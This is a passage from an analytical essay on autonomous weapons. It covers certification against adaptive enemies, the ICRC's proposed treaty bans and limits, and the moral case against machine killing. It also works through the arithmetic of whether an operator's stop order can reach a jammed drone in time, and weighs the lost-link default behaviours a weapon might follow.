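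Shorter windows reduce this risk. Suppose civilians enter the cell at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that some enter is then about 5% in a half-hour window and less than 2% in a ten-minute window. The real chances could be much higher, because people tend to flee when fighting starts, which is also when a commander is most likely to open the cell.

Shorter windows also mean more work. Staff responsible for 30 cells must renew one every minute if the windows last half an hour, and one every 20 seconds if they last ten minutes. At that pace, officers could approve cells as carelessly as overloaded operators approve strikes. Carey argues that commanders can choose cells large enough to allow proper review, but larger cells and longer windows make it more likely that civilians will enter unseen. He would also welcome maps drafted by AI, provided people make the final decision,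 but officers who trust those drafts too readily would bring automation bias into planning.

A better defence is to limit what the drone may attack. The families are in less danger from a drone that attacks only armoured vehicles than from one that attacks people, though they could still be near a vehicle when it explodes. Supporters can also point out that commanders already fire shells they cannot call back. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, and the gunner has chosen where to aim it, whereas the drone in this example has up to half an hour to choose its own target.

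### Certification against an enemy who adapts

A certified rating, like ARI's model cards, covers only the tricks that testers knew about. If a new decoy makes a farm vehicle look like an armoured one to a drone's sensors, every drone with the same software may make the same mistake, whatever its rating. Carey concedes that ratings do not guarantee safety, and says that militaries must work with imperfect certification.

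Mako describes partial remedies in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026). Runtime assurance software monitors a weapon's main software in flight and keeps it within limits that testers have checked. If it detects a problem, it can switch the weapon to a safer mode or hand control to an operator. However, the handover needs a communications link, and a convincing decoy may not set off any warning because the weapon appears to be working normally. Mako adds that jamming makes systems hard to validate, and that manufacturers' secrecy about their algorithms limits what government reviewers can examine. Software is also updated frequently, and a rating may not hold after an update.

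Certifiers could let ratings expire, and require new tests after each major update or each new form of enemy deception. This would take staff and money. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require tests against "adaptive adversaries". But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office responsible for testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

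The Pentagon also appears to struggle to monitor the AI systems it is building. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, Carey's scheme would depend much more heavily on this oversight, because a rating could replace a person's decision about a particular target.

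### No correction in flight

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) make the more general criticism that as weapons become more autonomous, human judgement moves into design and policy, and people have less influence at the moment of action. They would require human checkpoints at certain levels of risk and deeper human involvement in the most dangerous missions. Under jamming, a commander who insisted on such a checkpoint would have to accept that the drone might come back without attacking.

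Carey could answer that operators can still use a working link when a drone carries a preloaded map. Staff could set the limits before launch, and an operator could still watch the video and cancel an attack. This combination is safer than either method alone, as long as the commander does not draw larger cells or set longer windows because a late veto might be possible. An operator who saw the families at 14:20 could call off the drone if the link worked, but if it were jammed, the families would have to rely on the drone's ability to tell them and their vehicles from its targets until its permission ran out at 14:40.

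## The view that weapons beyond correction should be banned or confined

The staff who drew the map could have foreseen that families might cross the open ground at 14:20, because the village was close by. The ICRC holds that when commanders assess possible strikes in advance, they must allow for every reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. By that standard, a commander who could not rule out people leaving the village should not have let the drone choose its own targets there, even for half an hour.

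### Why a lost link calls for tighter limits

Jamming is a reason to restrict autonomy, although ARI calls it the strongest argument for autonomy. Once the link to the operator fails, civilians' safety depends entirely on what the planners foresaw, and planners have more to foresee when a weapon searches a larger area, flies for longer or is permitted to attack a wider range of targets.

Rough arithmetic shows how quickly the risk to civilians rises when a weapon searches a larger area for longer. Suppose a drone hunting armoured vehicles comes across two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, and mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a target. If it searches 5 square kilometres for half an hour, it meets five civilian vehicles and will attack one on about one flight in 200. If it searches 50 square kilometres for three hours, it meets 300 and, unless it finds a real target first, will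 attack one on about one flight in four.

Planners can choose where and when a weapon operates, but they cannot set its error rate, which an enemy can raise. The argument for not using a weapon at all applies when its designers cannot predict how its software will behave. Planners then have no initial estimate of the error rate, so they cannot know that any populated area is small enough to keep the harm acceptable.

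States accepted a similar principle for sea mines in 1907. A drifting mine can sink any ship that touches it, and the navy that laid it cannot recall it. The convention on automatic contact mines, which the ICRC treats as a precedent, required mines to be designed to become harmless when the user lost control of them.

### The ICRC's two bans and its limits

The ICRC has called for a treaty since 2021. The version in its position paper, first published in October 2025, would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

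One proposed ban covers weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using them to firing blind. It is particularly worried about software that keeps learning after activation, and about swarms whose behaviour emerges from many drones interacting, so a commander can at best estimate probabilities. The user must also understand how the sensors react to darkness, bad weather and enemy deception. A weapon that is predictable on a test range could therefore still be unlawful to use against an enemy who is spoofing it.

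The scope of this ban is unclear. The ICRC lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable, but does not say whether the learning must continue in the field. Engineers can freeze a trained image classifier before delivery so that it stops learning, but on a broad reading the ban could still cover most drones that recognise targets by camera.

The other ban covers weapons that target people. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound, and software that matches shapes and movements may miss the change. A soldier laying down a rifle can look similar to a sensor to one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since the ICRC notes that some states, including France and Belgium, read it as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, read it as a wish to negotiate. A swarm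 of such weapons could kill everyone who tried to surrender.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes these limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military objectives by nature.
- **Place and duration:** a restricted area and a restricted time.
- **Scale:** a cap on how much force the user can set in motion, including the number of attacks each weapon can make.
- **Situation:** only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
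- **Supervision:** a user who can monitor the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it, as far as this is feasible. Otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The supervision requirement allows weapons that nobody can contact. A self-destruct timer shortens the period in which a mistaken attack can happen, but it cannot correct one. Protection from a weapon without a communications link therefore depends on the limits on target, place, time, scale and situation.

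By August 2026 the draft text in Geneva contained no ban on targeting people, and negotiators had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offered wording for both. Its proposed ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. It would not protect a tank's crew from a weapon designed to recognise tanks.

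### What "by nature" excludes

In the law of armed conflict, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. It can contribute through its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a hotel by its use as a barracks, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it.

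All four can be lawful targets, but only the warship is likely to remain one throughout an autonomous weapon's flight. The hotel becomes civilian again when the soldiers leave. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to civilian service. A person who selects the bus as a target can check who is using it, while a target profile describes only the bus. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. A submarine's sonar signature is unlike a merchant ship's, but a utility truck requisitioned by an army may look exactly like one full of refugees.

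The limit would make drones less effective, because armies often move troops and ammunition in ordinary trucks, which a drone could attack only if a person selected them. An enemy could exploit this by using more civilian vehicles and jamming the operators' links. Even under the limit, an attack on military equipment could still be unlawful, since destroying an abandoned tank, for example, may offer no military advantage.

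### An anti-radar weapon at sea and over a city

A hypothetical loitering munition, similar to Harpy, homes in on one type of military radar. It searches for half an hour, has no link to an operator and can attack only once. A commander could launch it against a warship on the open sea or a mobile air-defence radar in a city.

| Proposed limit | Open sea | City |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Likely to pass if staff know how it responds to other ships' radars and to decoys | Doubtful, because buildings reflect signals and many transmitters are nearby |
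| No targeting of people | Passes; it detects radar signals | Passes; it detects radar signals |
| Military objective by nature | Passes | Passes |
| Place | A large area may be acceptable | Even a single block may contain civilians |
| Duration | Half an hour may be acceptable | Half an hour is probably too long, because people keep moving |
| Scale | Passes; one attack | Passes; one attack |
| No civilians present | Passes if staff can establish that the area is clear | Fails |
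| Supervision, or self-destruction | Can destroy itself over water | Self-destruction could injure people below |

Even at sea, the commander's staff need to know about shipping well outside the search area, because a fishing boat travelling at 10 knots covers about 9 kilometres in half an hour. If they cannot get that information, the weapon does not meet this view's conditions for use at sea either.

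A military radar is a military objective by nature wherever it stands, so the type of target does not distinguish the attack at sea from the attack on the city. The requirement that no civilians be present rules out the attack on the city. An enemy could deceive the weapon in either place with a transmitter that imitates the radar. A decoy on a buoy would probably waste a munition, but one on the roof of an apartment block could get the residents killed.

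This requirement goes further than the existing duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The ICRC accepts that, when a strike on a radar is part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the commander may judge the strike's military value in light of the whole attack. Under the proposed treaty, no military advantage would justify using the autonomous weapon over the city. The commander would have to attack the radar another way, such as with a missile aimed at a position that a person had checked.

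### Where campaigners agree with the ICRC and where they ask for more

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the Geneva meeting, supported limits on a weapon's targets, how long and where it operates, and how many attacks it makes, as well as the ability to deactivate it. The statement also supported a rule that only a human may change a weapon's targets or mission. A drone that follows a commander's stored map might comply, but one that changes its own task after losing contact would not.

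In an earlier statement, Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The ICRC's corresponding ban depends instead on predictability. A weapon that reliably attacked every radar of one type across a whole country for a week would be predictable, but its user would have little control over any particular strike. The ICRC would limit the time and area of its use, while Human Rights Watch might seek to ban the weapon itself if its design allowed no narrower use.

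Campaigners also put more weight on human rights law, which applies to policing as well as war. Human Rights Watch assessed autonomous weapons against six human rights principles in a 2025 report, according to Common Dreams. In *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction*, published by Amnesty International USA, Sabeh (2025) warns that police use would threaten the right to peaceful assembly, and that biased training data could lead software to single out some groups. The ICRC's position paper left law enforcement aside, but its August paper raised law enforcement as a reason to ban targeting people. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and matching a person to a stored description cannot establish that these conditions are met.

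Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) objects that the talks have come to focus on compliance with international law and risk playing down the wider importance of human control. The campaign would be concerned about machines killing people even if the killing were lawful.

### The moral argument against machine killing

The moral argument would apply even if better software removed all the errors that worry the ICRC. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, an essay on the ICRC's blog, Owuamanam (2026) says that deciding to end a human life requires a conscience. A person may authorise the weapon's deployment, but at the moment of killing nobody "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, draws on Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published in May 2026. Stop Killer Robots objects to any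 weapon that "reduces a person to a data point for killing". In August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC, called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line".

A sceptic could reply that a gunner who shells a trench does not choose which soldier dies either. The gunner does decide to kill whoever is in that trench now, but this differs only in degree from activating an autonomous weapon.

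The crew of a tank are a harder case for the moral argument. If an autonomous weapon finds and destroys their tank, nobody has chosen their deaths, yet the ICRC's ban would allow the attack. The argument about error gives a better reason to treat people and objects differently, because a soldier can stop being a lawful target in a second by surrendering, while a tank's status changes less quickly. The moral argument also requires more than human approval, because an operator who accepts a proposed strike every few seconds has probably not weighed anyone's death.

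Owuamanam mixes the two arguments when he compares autonomous weapons to poison. He says states banned poison because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills, so the comparison would not apply to a sufficiently predictable weapon. Someone who rejects the moral argument can still support the ban on targeting people because software may not recognise surrender, but they might change their mind if tests showed that it could.

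### Objections and replies

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of the states most able to build these weapons do not want one. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules at the Geneva conference in November 2026. An army that accepted the limits might face an enemy that had not. States that join may also leave. ThePrint reports that European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats.

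The ICRC concedes that efforts to eliminate mines have been hampered because major powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. But it says that mine casualties fell greatly after the 1997 ban, and that bans work best before armies have the weapon. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had fielded them. Stop Killer Robots wants willing states to go ahead without the others.

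Landmines are probably the better comparison for autonomous weapons used against vehicles and radars, since armies already have such weapons and jamming makes them more valuable. The ICRC says armies do not yet use autonomous weapons against people, which would make an early ban possible. That opportunity may be closing. Owuamanam cites a report that a loitering munition attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without a person authorising the strike. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update might turn a drone that looks for tanks into one that looks for people.

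Critics also worry that the limits would rule out defences already in service. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons, and Sabeh wants to regulate missile defences and loitering munitions, not prohibit them. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision would easily meet most of the limits. But a missile-defence battery that protects a city operates where civilians are present, so the ICRC's limit on situations, read literally, would forbid its autonomous mode. Negotiators would need to add an exception or define the area at risk more narrowly. Anti-vehicle mines, which remain legal, could also fail the limit on targets if a bus could set them off.

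The objection that precise weapons might spare civilians is harder to answer. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but it does not show that cruder weapons would have made those conflicts less deadly. A better reply is that a precise weapon hits the object chosen for it, which does not help civilians if the software has chosen the wrong one. An army can also keep the precision by having a person select the target and letting software steer the weapon to it.

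That alternative may be unavailable if the enemy is jamming the link. An army barred from sending an autonomous anti-tank drone into a village might shell the village instead and kill more people. The ICRC can answer that the law already restricts such shelling, and that the army may have to wait or give up the attack. Whether the limits would save lives there depends on whether the commander would do either.

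## Can a stop order reach the weapon in time?

An operator who notices a mistake during an attack can correct it only if a stop order takes effect before the weapon strikes. The weapon may already be too close to its target, or jamming, terrain or an attack on the operator may keep the order from arriving.

### How the seconds add up

An operator can override an attack if:

distance to target ÷ speed > time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect

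The distance is how far the weapon still has to fly when the first sign of the mistake appears. The time a stop order takes to have effect is how long the weapon needs to turn far enough to miss the target.

Suppose a drone is flying at 30 metres a second, and a school bus pulls up beside its target when the drone is 600 metres away, 20 seconds before impact. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice the bus and 5 to decide, the order takes 3 seconds to reach the drone, and the drone needs 1 second to turn away. The total is 17 seconds, so the drone turns away with 3 seconds left. If the bus appears when the drone is 300 metres away, only 10 seconds remain, and the drone hits while the operator is still deciding. With these invented numbers, the order comes too late if the drone is less than 510 metres from the target when the bus appears.

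A slower drone gives the operator more time. Molloy interviewed 38 people from the armed forces, government and industry in Ukraine and Australia for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, and one put the speed of a small attack drone at 60 kilometres an hour, or about 17 metres a second. At that speed the drone takes 18 seconds to cover 300 metres, which is barely enough time for the operator to stop it. An operator who was already watching the right part of the picture might notice the bus in 2 seconds instead of 8, which would reduce the cut-off for the faster drone from 510 metres to 330. A legal minimum such as ARI's five seconds covers only the decision, so it would not help an operator who noticed the bus too late or whose order was slow to arrive.

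Suppose three drones lock on to three vehicles at the same moment, each from 600 metres, and civilians appear beside all three vehicles. One supervisor has to check the videos in turn and takes 13 seconds per drone to notice the civilians and decide. The first drone turns away after 17 seconds. The orders to the second and third would take effect after 30 and 43 seconds, but both drones hit after 20. To save everyone, the supervisor would have needed the civilians to appear when the drones were almost 1.3 kilometres away.

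Even if a better display let the supervisor notice all three groups of civilians in the same 8 seconds, the second order would still be 2 seconds late. One order that stopped every drone would work, because the supervisor would have to decide only once. But it would also cancel any attacks that were going well, so a supervisor who had doubts about only one attack might hesitate to use it.

Such queues are not yet usual in Ukraine. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, found that forces there mostly use limited teams of people and machines rather than large swarms. But Ukraine's stated plan, as Carey describes it in an article for the Lieber Institute, is to have fewer operators supervise more aircraft, which would make the queues more common.

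### Why the link fails near the enemy

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so in open air a receiver twice as far away gets only a quarter of the power. The drone's receiver picks up the operator's signal and the jammer's noise together, and the link fails when the noise is too strong by comparison:

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

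If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the operator and 2 kilometres from the jammer, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10 ÷ 2)², or 25, times as strong as the operator's. If the drone flies another kilometre straight towards the jammer, the distances become 11 and 1 kilometres, and the ratio rises to 121. A jammer near the target therefore has its greatest advantage at the end of the flight, when the operator can see most clearly what the drone is about to hit.

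Moving the operator's transmitter from 10 kilometres to 5 would lower the ratio from 25 to about 6, but it would also put the transmitter within reach of more enemy weapons. Raising the transmitter's power would also help, though a stronger signal is easier for the enemy to locate.

The formula applies to open air, identical antennas and a jammer that puts all its power on the operator's channel. Real links can tolerate some noise, and a link that hops between frequencies makes the jammer spread its power across them, so a ratio of 25 does not always mean the link is broken.

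Terrain, on the other hand, usually weakens the operator's signal more than that of a jammer beside the target. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack quadcopters that a pilot steers using video goggles. The team's drones began to lose their radio connection as they neared the ground, because obstacles blocked the path to an operator who might be 10 kilometres away. A hill or a tall building could therefore block a stop order even when nobody was jamming.

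Jamming may also cut the control signal before it cuts the video. A jammer beside the target is close to the drone, which receives the control signal, but far from the operator, who receives the video. The operator may therefore still see a school bus on the screen after losing the ability to call off the attack.

### What terminal guidance does after lock-on

Pilots of ordinary FPV drones could sometimes prepare for losing the link near the ground by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting momentum carry it the rest of the way. Nobody could stop the drone once the link was lost, but it often missed small targets. A drone with terminal guidance can't be stopped after losing its link either, but it can keep steering toward the target.

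Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment and a former drone operator, says in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that operators often lose the signal to Russian jamming shortly before impact. If they have already marked the target, the software can finish the attack alone.

The software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to steer towards the target, as the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. He adds that the software does not understand the situation as an operator does. If a child runs up to a marked truck, a tracker that follows only the truck's shape will keep steering towards it, because that shape has not changed.

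Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one such attack. The drone loses its signal several times early in the video. At 56 seconds, the screen shows that the drone is waiting for the operator to confirm a target. By 1:02, about six seconds later, it has locked on and the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The drone then flies to the marked point without further input from the operator.

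One widely reported module, the TFL-1, steers the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. At 30 metres a second, that takes between 13 and 17 seconds. The operator in the earlier example needed 17 seconds, so even a perfect link would probably not save anyone who appeared after the software took over, and faster communications would do little to help. At 17 metres a second, the same stretch takes between 24 and 30 seconds. An operator could still step in during that time, and the main problem is keeping the link.

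Russia uses a similar division of labour. The developers of its Tyuvik attack drone say it homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

On longer flights, it is less clear where human input ends. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance spread among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and then among fixed-wing drones that hit supply lines far behind the front. One of these is the Hornet, which HuffPost describes as having a Starlink satellite terminal that lets a distant operator choose the target. But Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine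 using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

Both descriptions may be accurate if Ukraine uses the Hornet in two ways. Wood and colleagues distinguish software that makes the final choice of target within limits set by people from software that takes over when a connection fails. If Brown is right, some Hornets make that final choice themselves, and people may never make a decision about a particular truck.

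Other evidence suggests that this remains unusual. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. Kostiuk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, but the campaign with fixed-wing drones began in earnest that spring. In August, Zhluktenko still said that humans played a significant role in every system in use, especially in choosing the target. One of UNN's experts thinks an operator could also guide a drone to the right area and let it search from there. He warns that a drone left to fly 200 kilometres alone might make an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

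### Hit rates: what soldiers counted and what makers claim

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's flights in 2024 and 2025, before terminal guidance was common. In 43% of sorties, the drone reached, correctly identified and hit its target, and its charge exploded. The rate falls to between 20% and 30% if missions the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference also count as failures. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties, jamming by Ukrainian forces who had not warned the team in about 3%, and interference from other drones in at least another 3%.

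These figures come from one team in one busy sector, and Jajcay does not say how many flights they cover. But he had no product to sell, and he explains what he counted.

The best-known figure for drones with terminal guidance is much less reliable. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that a module costing about $70 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law raised hit rates from 20% to 80%. The data are preliminary and come from one brigade, and no independent test appears to have confirmed them. A change in what was counted could also explain much of the improvement. Jajcay's team could have reported either 43% or less than 30% for the same flights, depending on whether it counted declined missions. A unit that counted declined missions only before it received the module would therefore appear to improve even if the module did nothing.

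Jajcay's figures also allow a rough estimate of what terminal guidance could achieve by defeating jamming alone. If every drone that enemy jamming brought down had hit its target and exploded, his team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. In another 10% or so of sorties the drone hit but the charge failed, so the share of drones that at least reached the target could have risen to about 84%. A rate of 80% is therefore possible, but only if nearly every jammed flight succeeded or the software also corrected many of the pilots' ordinary misses.

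Even a genuine result from one brigade may not hold elsewhere. The software's training images have to suit the type of drone, the camera and the sector of the front, CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense.

Soldiers' accounts support the general claim that the software helps. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot, call sign Mex, describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and says the drone could not have reached it without additional guidance. His testimony about reaching the target is believable, but it is weaker evidence that the target was a Russian tank.

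Hit rates are little help in judging how often operators can stop an attack, and no army appears to have published how often its operators tried or how often they succeeded. The figures do show that jamming was common. When Jajcay's team was jammed, the attack usually failed, but with terminal guidance, many of the same flights would end in a strike that nobody could stop.

### Attacks on operators

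Russia can kill the person using a link instead of jamming it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece, describes attacks since 2024 by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. The article does not name the brigades, and these are probably among the worst cases, but they show that an enemy can remove most of a unit's human supervision within days.

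Replacing those people takes much longer. Jajcay says that the standard course for Ukrainian drone pilots lasts about five weeks and that training a highly skilled pilot can take months. After heavy losses, a brigade would have fewer people watching the videos, and many of them would be slower to notice and decide. It would also have a strong reason to buy drones that need less supervision.

Operators are easiest to find through the signals their equipment sends out. Molloy calls the operator "Target #1" and advises units to keep antennas and ground stations away from the crew. The separation may save the crew when a missile hits the antenna, but any drone in flight still loses its link.

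Ukraine is also moving some operators far to the rear. In April 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced wider use of remote control for interceptors (drones that shoot down other drones), so that pilots could fly them from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad. This makes the pilots much safer, but the distance in the jamming formula is measured from the drone to the last transmitter, not to the pilot. Unless the drone uses a satellite, an antenna must still be within range of it, and the enemy can still attack that antenna. The longer route may also delay a stop order slightly.

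### Cables, relays and directional links

A fibre-optic drone's cable carries both the video and the operator's orders. It is immune to jamming and keeps the connection inside buildings and basements, where a radio signal would fail. Fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Many drones still depend on radio, so Kostiuk and colleagues exaggerate when they say the cable made the contest over jamming obsolete.

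The cable's spool adds weight to the drone, which reduces the explosive it can carry and makes it less agile. Branches can snag the cable, so drones crossing the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region had to fly slowly, and soldiers shot them down with shotguns. In 2025 a fibre-optic drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio drone of similar range. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres for January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50.

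The cable also limits what an operator can do after calling off an attack. Jajcay explains that a fibre-optic drone cannot easily circle or double back because it might tangle its own cable. A pilot who has doubts about a truck can steer away from it, but may be unable to go round for a second look. The cable does not help an operator who is slow to notice, either. Even if it cut the transmission time in the earlier example from 3 seconds to almost nothing, the operator would still need 14 seconds, and the faster drone would cover 300 metres in 10 seconds.

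A relay drone hovers between the operator and the attack drone and repeats their signals. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the attack drone and the relay is only 4, the jamming ratio falls from 25 to 4 at the same transmission power. A relay high in the air can also have a line of sight over the hill that blocks the operator's signal. But a relay needs its own aircraft and crew. One of Molloy's interviewees describes a single mission that used a separate relay group alongside pilots, scouts, technicians, a driver and a commander. An adversary who shoots down the relay also cuts off every drone that depends on it.

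A directional link concentrates the signal in a narrow beam, or uses an antenna on the drone that receives mainly from one direction. In the example with a ratio of 25, an antenna that received the operator's signal 25 times better than the jammer's would make the two equally strong. A satellite terminal works partly this way, because it points at the sky and most jammers are on the ground. But the antenna has to keep pointing the right way, and HuffPost notes that sharp turns and steep descents can break the Hornet's connection to the satellites. Attacks often end in a steep descent, so the operator may have a good link for most of the flight and lose it in the final dive.

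| Link | What it restores | Range | Weight and handling | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | Video and stop orders, even indoors | Typically 15–25 km in January 2026; later reports of 40–50 km | Heavy spool; cable can snag; hard to circle | No radio signal to detect, but a slow drone is easier to shoot |
| Relay drone | A stronger signal and a view over obstacles | Reaches beyond the operator's own line of sight | Needs a second aircraft and more crew | The relay and its crew become targets |
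| Directional or satellite link | A stronger signal compared with the jamming | Over 100 miles with a satellite | Antenna must keep pointing correctly; contact may fail in a dive | A narrow beam is harder to detect, but ground antennas remain targets |

### Where an operator can still stop an attack

Override works best when a slow drone on a fibre-optic cable flies over open ground and one operator has nothing else to watch. The operator can then cancel the attack until the drone is a few hundred metres from its target. Soldiers also land these drones beside a road and wait, sometimes for hours, for a vehicle to pass. During the wait, the operator can study the traffic and decide not to attack, so no stop order is needed. But once the drone takes off again, the vehicle may be very close.

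A stop order can also reach a radio drone while it is high enough to have a clear path to the operator and far enough from enemy jammers. The drone usually loses this link during its descent. A relay can maintain the link for longer, as long as the relay stays in the air.

On a long flight, the operator has plenty of time to recall the drone before it reaches the area. A drone flying at 30 metres a second would take about an hour and a half to cover 100 miles, and an operator with a satellite link could recall it at any point if new information arrived. But if the drone dives as soon as its software finds a truck, the operator again has only a few seconds to stop it and may also lose the satellite link. Stopping a strike in time is harder when one person supervises many drones. A supervisor who needed 13 seconds to check each of 100 drones would take almost 22 minutes to check them all once.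 Some of Ukraine's special forces also plan for losing contact on these missions and equip their drones to continue navigating alone, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026).

When interceptors work without approval, a supervisor has almost no chance to override an individual interception. The Cipher Brief describes Ukraine's Octopus, which can attack incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, and argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. That is plausible when the targets are uncrewed and heading for a city. A supervisor could stop the system before the next interception, but probably not during one that takes a fraction of a second.

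An operator is least able to stop a radio-controlled drone that has locked on near the ground, close to a jammer. The drone may be only 400 metres from the target when the software takes over, and the link may already have failed. In practice, the operator has to veto the strike earlier, by refusing to mark the target.

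## What should a weapon do when contact is lost?

If the link fails before the operator can cancel an attack, the weapon follows its lost-link default, which its designers or the unit using it must choose before launch. It might finish the attack, look for a target on its own, circle, fly home, disarm itself or blow itself up. An enemy who knows or guesses the default can exploit it by jamming the link.

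### Six defaults

| Default | What people keep | What the adversary gains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to an approved target | The choice of target, but no veto | A strike that nobody can call off if the scene changes |
| Continue searching | Only the limits they set before launch | A chance to lure the weapon onto a decoy while nobody is watching |
| Wait | The decision, if the link comes back in time | Time to move the target or run down the battery |
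| Return | The weapon, and the decision whether to try again | A failed attack, and perhaps a trail to the launch site |
| Disarm | Confidence that the weapon will not attack | A failed attack, and perhaps an intact drone to study |
| Self-destruct | Confidence that the weapon will neither reach its target nor fall into enemy hands | One destroyed drone each time the jamming works |

In Ukraine, the usual default seems to be that a drone continues to an approved target, judging by The Cipher Brief's report that software there mostly handles terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance. A drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck carries out a human decision, but one based only on what the operator knew before contact was lost.

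A drone that continues searching acts on a much vaguer decision, because people have chosen only an area, a period and a type of target. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that Ukraine tested drones with authority to select and kill targets without human oversight (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Kyiv has not confirmed this, and officially Ukraine fields no system that can select and attack targets without human involvement. Even if Kokhanovskyy is right, one test would not show that Ukrainian units use this default in combat.

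Waiting suits a weapon that uses little power while it waits. A ground robot, or a drone that has landed beside a road, can wait for hours, but a small quadcopter in the air may have only a few minutes of battery left. A weapon set to wait therefore also needs a default action for when its battery runs low.

Returning saves the drone and lets the crew study any recorded video before they try again. But a one-way attack drone may not have enough battery for the trip, and a drone that flies straight home can lead the enemy to its operators. Sending it to an empty field away from the crew would be safer. Returning also depends on navigation, so an enemy who spoofs the satellite signals might bring the drone down on the enemy's side of the front.

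A disarmed drone still has to come down somewhere, with its explosive on board. Self-destruction prevents the enemy from capturing the drone, but it is safer over the sea than over a town.

### When stopping is better than continuing

Let *q* be the chance that the approval no longer holds by the time the weapon strikes, *B* the benefit of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a wrong one. Continuing is then worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qH* on average. If stopping is worth nothing either way, it is the better choice when:

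*q* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

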